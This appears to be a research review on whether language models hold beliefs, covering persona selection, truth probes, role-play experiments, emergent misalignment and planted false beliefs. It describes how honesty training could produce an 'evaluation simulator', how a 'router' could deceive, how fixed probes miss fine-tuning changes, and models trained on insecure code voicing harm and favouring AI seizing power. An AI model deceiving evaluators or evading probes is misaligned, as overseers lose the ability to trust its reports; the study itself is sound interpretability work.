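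The simulated knowers need not be human or less capable than the system itself. A system with harmful goals might have an excellent model of what a well-intentioned system would believe. A system might also represent a near-copy of itself that is wrong about one thing, because it is useful to reason about what would follow from being wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues find it moderately plausible that a system stores its own knowledge in some distinctive way, but they couldn't think of a way to search for it. Causal tests might help distinguish the system's own beliefs from those it attributes to others. Changing its representation of a rival's beliefs should change its predictions about the rival, while changing its own beliefs should change its plans even when no rival is involved. But this distinction would be hard to draw in a base model, which only predicts text.

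So far, the evidence comes from much simpler cases, such as the probes that tracked the opinion of Alice, the invented expert. If the argument applies to more capable systems, an internal reading could be coherent and match every known answer, yet reflect the beliefs of the wrong knower. Honesty training could fail in the same way, by tying the model's answers to any simulated knower who was right about the training questions. If that knower is the evaluator, the result is an evaluation simulator.

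### How post-training selects a character

The arguments so far concern base models, but most people use post-trained models. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of the simulated characters, which they call the Assistant, rather than replacing the characters with a new kind of mind. They distinguish this character from the AI assistant, the whole system that people use.

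During pretraining, the network learns to simulate characters because this helps it predict text. In a story from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this story requires some representation of what each character knows and wants.

Post-training then supplies examples of how the Assistant responds. To predict the effect of an example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on it should make the Assistant more like that character. Their evidence comes from how models generalise from training, how assistants behave and what researchers have found inside the networks:

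- **Narrow training can change the whole character.** Models that researchers trained to put security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect.
- **Descriptions can change behaviour.** Researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told it to answer as Pangolin, it did so in German, although the training contained no examples of German answers.
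- **Assistants sometimes speak as if they were human.** Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues think this happens because the network bases the Assistant partly on the human characters it learned to simulate in pretraining.
- **Post-trained models reuse internal features from pretraining.** In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the effect of the insecure code was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found a direction for Assistant-like behaviour in base models too, where it seemed to represent helpful human professionals.

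One critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result for insecure code equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so one might have expected training on it to produce a careless Assistant. A defender replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate. The archaic bird names are more convincing evidence because few people today would use them, but the critic would still rather see surprising predictions made from the theory in advance.

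Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but are more cautious about attributing them to the network. If they are right, honesty training could make the Assistant say what it believes, but the network might still contain information that is not among the Assistant's beliefs.

A character in a novel can say things the author doesn't believe. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may be wrong too. In a language model, honesty training would apply to the character, while researchers reading the internals would have to establish whether they had found the character's belief or the author's.

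### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does. They discuss several views of what else might be involved, and these views have different consequences for training a model to report honestly and for reading its internals.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What honesty training could miss | What researchers would look for in the internals |
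|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral engine with no goals, which simulates the Assistant | Facts the engine uses but does not attribute to the Assistant | The Assistant's beliefs and the engine's model of the world |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character answers | The reason for the choice | The mechanism, and what the unused characters know |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | The actor's own beliefs | The actor's beliefs, probably in a familiar form |
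| Author or narrative | A story in which the Assistant is a character | Where the story is heading | Expectations about the rest of the story |
| Shoggoth | An alien agent, named after a fictional monster, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes | The agent's beliefs and goals | Beliefs that may not resemble human ones |

The router view allows a model to deceive without simulating anyone who lies. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers then train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to answer as Alice normally and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up.

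Bob doesn't know what happened, so his part of the network may show no intention to deceive. Training Bob to be honest would only reinforce "I don't know". To find the missing information, researchers would have to look for what Alice knows while Bob is speaking, or read it from a model of the world that the two share.

The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. Without that formatting, post-trained models usually behave like base models and show no sign of having their own goals. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

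Another experiment is harder to explain if a post-trained model only predicts text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message announcing the result of a coin toss. The Assistant would solve a problem about dice if the coin landed heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. In variants of the experiment, it also gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%.

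The user was supposed to be reporting the toss, so the Assistant's preferences should not have mattered. They may have influenced the network's other predictions, or the network may have acquired similar preferences of its own. In either case, 88% is hard to interpret as a belief about a coin. Researchers who use a post-trained model's output probabilities to measure its beliefs may sometimes also be measuring its preferences.

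Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could give a model goals that don't belong to any character it simulates. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from simulating people. But post-training expanded greatly in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona selection model becoming less useful for predicting what assistants do.

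### The model, the conversation or the character

Philosophers have also asked what a language model's beliefs would belong to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that people talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether it has a genuine mind. He identifies this quasi-agent with a thread, meaning a conversation and the processing that continues it.

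*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews this debate. An early account by Shanahan and others described models as role-playing a wide range of characters. This account could suggest that there is no believer at all, since the network is too unlike an agent and the characters don't last. Shanahan later proposed that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context.

Chalmers rejects the model as the believer partly because its parameters do not change during a conversation and its behaviour varies so much between contexts. A particular computer is no better a candidate, since one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can process many conversations at once. A conversation can also continue even if the company running the service switches models partway through.

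Beckmann and Butlin disagree about that last case. As a model processes a text, it stores information at each position for later positions to retrieve. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before it wrote the line's first word. If another model took over after the first two words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit". The same model on another computer would rebuild almost exactly the same stored information from the text. They therefore favour the *virtual instance*, one model running on one conversation, over the thread.

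The stored information also matters for a more sceptical view, that characters exist only in the user's imagination and have no beliefs. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) calls people who hold this view "illusionists" and names Jonathan Birch as a defender of it. Beckmann and Butlin take Birch to argue that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and they reply that the stored information is a much richer connection. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token alone can draw on earlier ones through 64,000 separate links. This is good evidence of continuity, but it doesn't show that the states are beliefs.

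In two further proposals, the character holds the beliefs. In the *instance-persona* view, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the character changes. In the *model-persona* view, a character is the same mind in every conversation where it appears, because the same mechanisms in the network produce it.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how a character persists, using a conversation that had led Qwen3 32B to speak as a conscious being. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations for its earlier replies slightly towards the Assistant character, without changing any of the words, and the model called itself a "language model" all ten times. The character therefore seems to persist partly through these activations, not only through the transcript. The result is preliminary, and it concerns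 how the model described itself rather than what it believed about the world.

Both proposals have awkward consequences. A character that appears halfway through a conversation can use everything the model stored earlier, so it would start with another mind's memories. People usually regard the railway worker Phineas Gage as the same person before and after an iron rod went through his brain, even though his personality changed radically.

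In the model-persona view, one mind could believe both a claim and its opposite, because two users could tell the same character contradictory news. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind would have separate branches, and that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The view also requires characters to be distinct rather than blend into one another, and so far the evidence for this is only partial.

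*The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundaries of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model and the persona. The choice of boundary determines whose beliefs an honest answer reports and how widely a reading of the model's internals applies.

| Who holds the belief | What an honest answer reports | Where an internal reading applies |
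|---|---|---|
| The model | What the network has learned, whatever the conversation | In every conversation |
| A thread or virtual instance | What it has concluded so far | In that conversation |
| A character in one conversation | What that character believes | While that character is present |
| A character across conversations | What that character believes in this branch | Wherever the character appears, except for beliefs specific to a branch |

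Experiments could help decide between these options. Beckmann and Butlin say that mind-like states that change with the character would support the persona views, while states that stay the same when the character changes would tend to undermine them.

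## What happens to a model's beliefs when it plays a character

A language model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. If playing a character changes only what a model says, the reading of its internals for that claim should stay close to "false". If each character has its own beliefs, the reading should move towards "true", and the model should also defend the claim and reason from it. In the causal model of an answer, the first outcome is a change in the reporting rule and the second a change in the belief.

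### Fifteen characters from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested these predictions on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3 8B. Both models are post-trained. The characters the researchers chose were ten historical people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

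For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 that they would have rejected. The first set for Darwin included the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Both sets are false and cover similar topics, so a difference between them should come from the character and not from a general tendency to rate falsehoods higher.

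The researchers used four ways of producing a character and one way of changing a model's outlook more broadly:

- a system prompt describing the character's era, knowledge and way of speaking
- up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt that gave facts about the character's life without the name
- persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- character training, a longer process in which the model learns from answers based on a written account of the character's outlook, and then from self-descriptions written in character
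- fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects too

The last effect is called *emergent misalignment*, and training on insecure code also produces it.

Llama identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only about half the time with 32 biographical facts.

To see what the model treated as true, the researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements of ordinary fact. They put the readings on a common scale:

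score = (probe's output − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

An average falsehood scores 0 and an average truth scores 1. If the average output were −4 for falsehoods and 4 for truths, a claim whose output rose from −1 to −0.6 would go from a score of 0.375 to 0.425, a change of 0.05.

They also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, they made the model assert a false claim, asked whether it was sure, and told it that many experts disagreed. In the other, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it. A judge model graded whether the model defended the claim in the first test and reasoned from it in the second.

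### How far the readings moved

The results for Llama were as follows.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 34% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning had little effect on the readings. Readings for the character's false beliefs ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would have accepted. The false beliefs must have started at about 0.38, well above the reading for an ordinary falsehood, presumably because outdated science sounds plausible. When challenged, the model often withdrew a false claim, such as Darwin's belief in the aether, while still speaking as the character.

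The character still made some difference. The fine-tuned models defended 14% of the falsehoods the character would have believed, but only 0.5% of those the character would have rejected. System prompts and biographical facts lowered the probe's output for every kind of statement, including true ones, but least for the character's false beliefs.

Character training had a larger effect. The models defended 62% of the character's false beliefs and 13.5% of the other falsehoods. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The probe rated truths rejected in the character's era as less true than before, which did not happen with prompting or persona fine-tuning.

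The misaligned model's 0.28 is the average for two kinds of falsehood, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Ordinary factual errors moved by only 0.01. None of the medical advice concerned the Holocaust or Stalin, so the training had changed how the model represented claims on subjects the training did not cover.

The last two rows of the table are hard to compare. The 0.12 is the difference between how far the believed and the rejected falsehoods moved at layer 30, while the 0.28 is a single movement at layer 56. Sturgeon and colleagues also report that on Llama, a probe trained on plain text does no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 when the statements are in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe works, the figure for character training is 0.20, which is much closer to 0.28. The misaligned model's 56% also covers 13 categories of claim, not just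 the two about atrocities.

Readings and behaviour partly agreed in the persona fine-tuned models, which were more likely to defend statements with higher scores. The rate rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one above. In the misaligned model, the score did not predict which claims within a category the model would defend.

### When the truth direction rotates

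Fine-tuning can change a model's truth direction. Researchers measure the change by the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layer 56 of Llama, the average cosine was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.40 after character training, and 0.58 in the misaligned model.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, with false statements averaging (0, 0) and true ones (1, 0), so a probe can use the first number as its score. Training then moves the true statements' average to (0.6, 0.8). It is as far from the false average as before, but the old probe scores it 0.6, as if the model had become less sure that those statements are true. A false statement that has moved halfway to the new true average is at (0.3, 0.4), and the old probe scores it 0.3 instead of 0.5.

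Researchers can correct this by training a new probe on the changed model, or by keeping the old direction and resetting the scale so that true statements score 1 again. In the example, both methods give 0.5. Sturgeon and colleagues used new probes for every fine-tuned model, then checked the results with the old ones.

| Measured on Llama at layer 56 | New probe | Old probe, old scale | Old probe, new scale |
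|---|---|---|---|
| Character training, difference between believed and rejected falsehoods | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Emergent misalignment, denial of atrocities | 0.29 | 0.48 | not reported |

The movement was towards "true" in every case, so retraining the probe did not create it. But its size depended heavily on the method. With the old probe and the old scale, character training seemed to have hardly any effect, while emergent misalignment seemed to have a larger effect than with a new probe.

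A developer who kept using one fixed probe would therefore have noticed the misaligned model but could easily have missed the character-trained one. Retraining the probe after each round of fine-tuning helps, but if the fine-tuning also changed the model's beliefs about the facts used as labels, it would corrupt the new probe.

### Selecting a character or changing a worldview

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains without changing the model's beliefs about the world, whereas emergent misalignment changes some of those beliefs. For historical characters, this fits the persona selection model.

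The difference doesn't seem to come from the amount of training. With 7,049 examples each, training on bad medical advice moved the relevant falsehoods by 0.44, while training Llama to be Ada Lovelace moved the falsehoods relevant to her by 0.17. The misaligned model defended 46% of its claims, and the Lovelace model defended 3%. Training another model on insecure code again moved denials of atrocities further towards "true" than any other kind of falsehood, though less far than training on medical advice did. It moved falsehoods in favour of betrayal and of AI seizing power even further in the opposite direction.

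Other results fit the theory less well. The researchers take the rotation of the truth direction as a sign that emergent misalignment reaches deeper than role-play, but character training rotated it further. Character training also changed how the models rated modern truths. Thorough enough training can apparently make a character part of what a model treats as true, so role-play and emergent misalignment may differ only in degree.

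Emergent misalignment might also select a malicious character who denies atrocities. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compare the misaligned model with one trained on the same amount of data to play someone with those views.

The misaligned model's stubbornness is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the model also often defended false statements about harmless subjects, such as which ocean is the largest. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to stick to whatever it has already said. They also acknowledge that the probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. Some of the claims, such as that Stalin was a great leader, are partly value judgements, so a higher probe reading might reflect approval. That explanation works less well for denials that an atrocity happened, and the readings for those shifted just as much.

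### Conversations and prompts that reverse the reading

Other studies have found large changes in internal readings without any fine-tuning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers. An ordinary truth probe then rated the false answers as true, so it had been detecting which answer was expected. They trained a better probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to separate true answers from false ones in both cases.

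The researchers then gave the model the text of earlier conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI came to describe itself as conscious. In another, an AI talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The probe's readings hardly changed for basic science questions, but they reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, with false answers now scoring higher than true ones. When the text was a debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

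Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also reversed the readings with a prompt. They were studying how deeply a model can come to believe a planted falsehood, and they tried 24 of these, mainly on the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

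- *Prompting.* Claude wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the claim, and the researchers used the most convincing.
- *Direct editing.* An existing method changed the parameters that link a subject to a fact about it.
- *Document training.* They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

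Direct editing worked poorly, but prompting and document training both produced models that used the falsehood in practical tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use that temperature in code for a smart oven, and might allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. After either method, standard truth probes also classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false.

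The researchers tested both methods by telling each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was one of the most absurd. The researchers also told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It went along with the claim when asked directly but did badly when it also had to examine its reasoning, so the document-trained models were probably doing more than pretending.

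A prompt can reverse the readings here, but Darwin's prompt barely moved them. A more likely explanation than the position of the statement is that the prompts and conversations in the other two studies asserted the claims that the researchers tested, while Darwin's prompt described a Victorian naturalist and never mentioned the aether. A model may treat an assertion as evidence, at least for the rest of that conversation, but treat a role as an instruction about how to speak. Nobody has tested this directly. Position is probably not the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed statements where Slocum and colleagues had.

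A reversed reading is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems, since the prompted models gave up their claims so easily. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probes still told most of the planted falsehoods from real facts. They failed on the most plausible falsehoods planted by training on documents, including all of those about events after the model's original training data ended. A probe that succeeds may only have detected a trace of the training that planted the claim, so success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

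Document training can also leave a model with inconsistent beliefs. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### A character's belief and the facts of the story

Besides playing characters, models have to keep track of what other people believe, and a probe might pick up one of those beliefs by mistake. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that a model's own beliefs can be told apart from the beliefs it attributes to others. In one of the paper's stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, which a colleague then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others.

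They trained two sets of probes on Mistral 7B Instruct, one to predict whether a statement about the milk was true in the story and the other to predict whether Noor believed it. Both used the activations of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads were no use for predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

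To test whether the model used this information, the researchers steered the heads towards "Noor believes this, but it is false". Accuracy on stories where the character was mistaken rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on the other stories fell from 95% to 85%. Steering in random directions changed almost nothing. A similar model, DeepSeek 7B Chat, improved from 47% to 74% on stories where the character was mistaken.

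Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing view as the model's own belief. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the story states what is in the jug, and a model can follow it without believing that Noor exists. They found that the model separates what a story presents as fact from what a character in it thinks. Its representation of the character's beliefs seems to be less stable. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and fine-tuning but are easily disturbed by changes to the prompt. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), adds that representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable.

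### Evidence from pretrained models

Nearly all of these results come from post-trained models, in which training has already favoured one character, the assistant. The best evidence about pretrained models comes from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), which tested pretrained versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo with 7 or 14 billion parameters on short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After a few examples, the models could give both Anna's belief and the true colour.

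The researchers used distributed alignment search to find which activations controlled the colour in the answer. They searched using only questions about Anna's belief, then made the same kind of change for questions about reality. The change had 87% to 95% as much effect on these as on the belief questions, so the models seem to store a believed colour and a real one in the same form.

A separate set of activations, at the end of the question, determined whether the model retrieved the real colour or the one Anna believed. The researchers took these activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object, with a different colour, and inserted them into a question that the model would have answered with the real colour. In every case, the answer changed to the colour Anna believed, never to the colour from the other text. Inserting activations from a statement about reality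 had the opposite effect. OLMo's accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero when the researchers removed the part that selects beliefs. This suggests that the model normally uses that part, and that the search did not just create a new pathway.

The models kept both colours available in a common form and selected one when the question came. Both simple predictions therefore look too crude, since the models had no separate store for Anna's beliefs and did more than change their wording at the end. Someone who read only the stored colour could find "blue" without learning whether the model took it to be real or only Anna's opinion. But both colours came from the prompt, and the model was describing Anna, not speaking as her, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to facts learned in pretraining when a pretrained model writes as someone who rejects them.

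*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) includes one direct comparison of a model before and after post-training. The researchers gave eight post-trained models from six companies two surveys that psychologists use with people. One has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, with results from 5,171 adults for comparison. The other has 42 questions offering 119 positions on subjects such as human nature and morality. Each model took each survey ten times.

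The eight models agreed completely on 53 of the 119 positions. On average, they rated the world below the human mean on all four scales of the first survey. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B answered that survey much as people do, but its post-trained version rated the world as significantly less good, safe and alive.

Telling the models they were philosophers or AI agents did not change their answers to the first survey, and telling them they were tax accountants changed the answers only slightly. The same prompts changed more answers on the second survey, especially when the accountant helped clients evade tax. After two copies of a model talked freely for 60 messages, scores rose on all four scales of the first survey. Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that worldviews lie deeper than personas but can still be changed.

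The surveys recorded only what the models said, so they can't show whether a prompt changed what a model believes or how it reports its beliefs. We would also expect human-like scores, such as the pretrained model's, from a system that predicts how an average person would reply, whatever the system believes. Post-training may have given Llama a gloomier view of the world, or it may have selected a character who gives more cautious answers. Truth probes would not easily settle the question, because they are trained on statements labeled true or false, and there are no agreed facts for labeling statements about whether the world is good.
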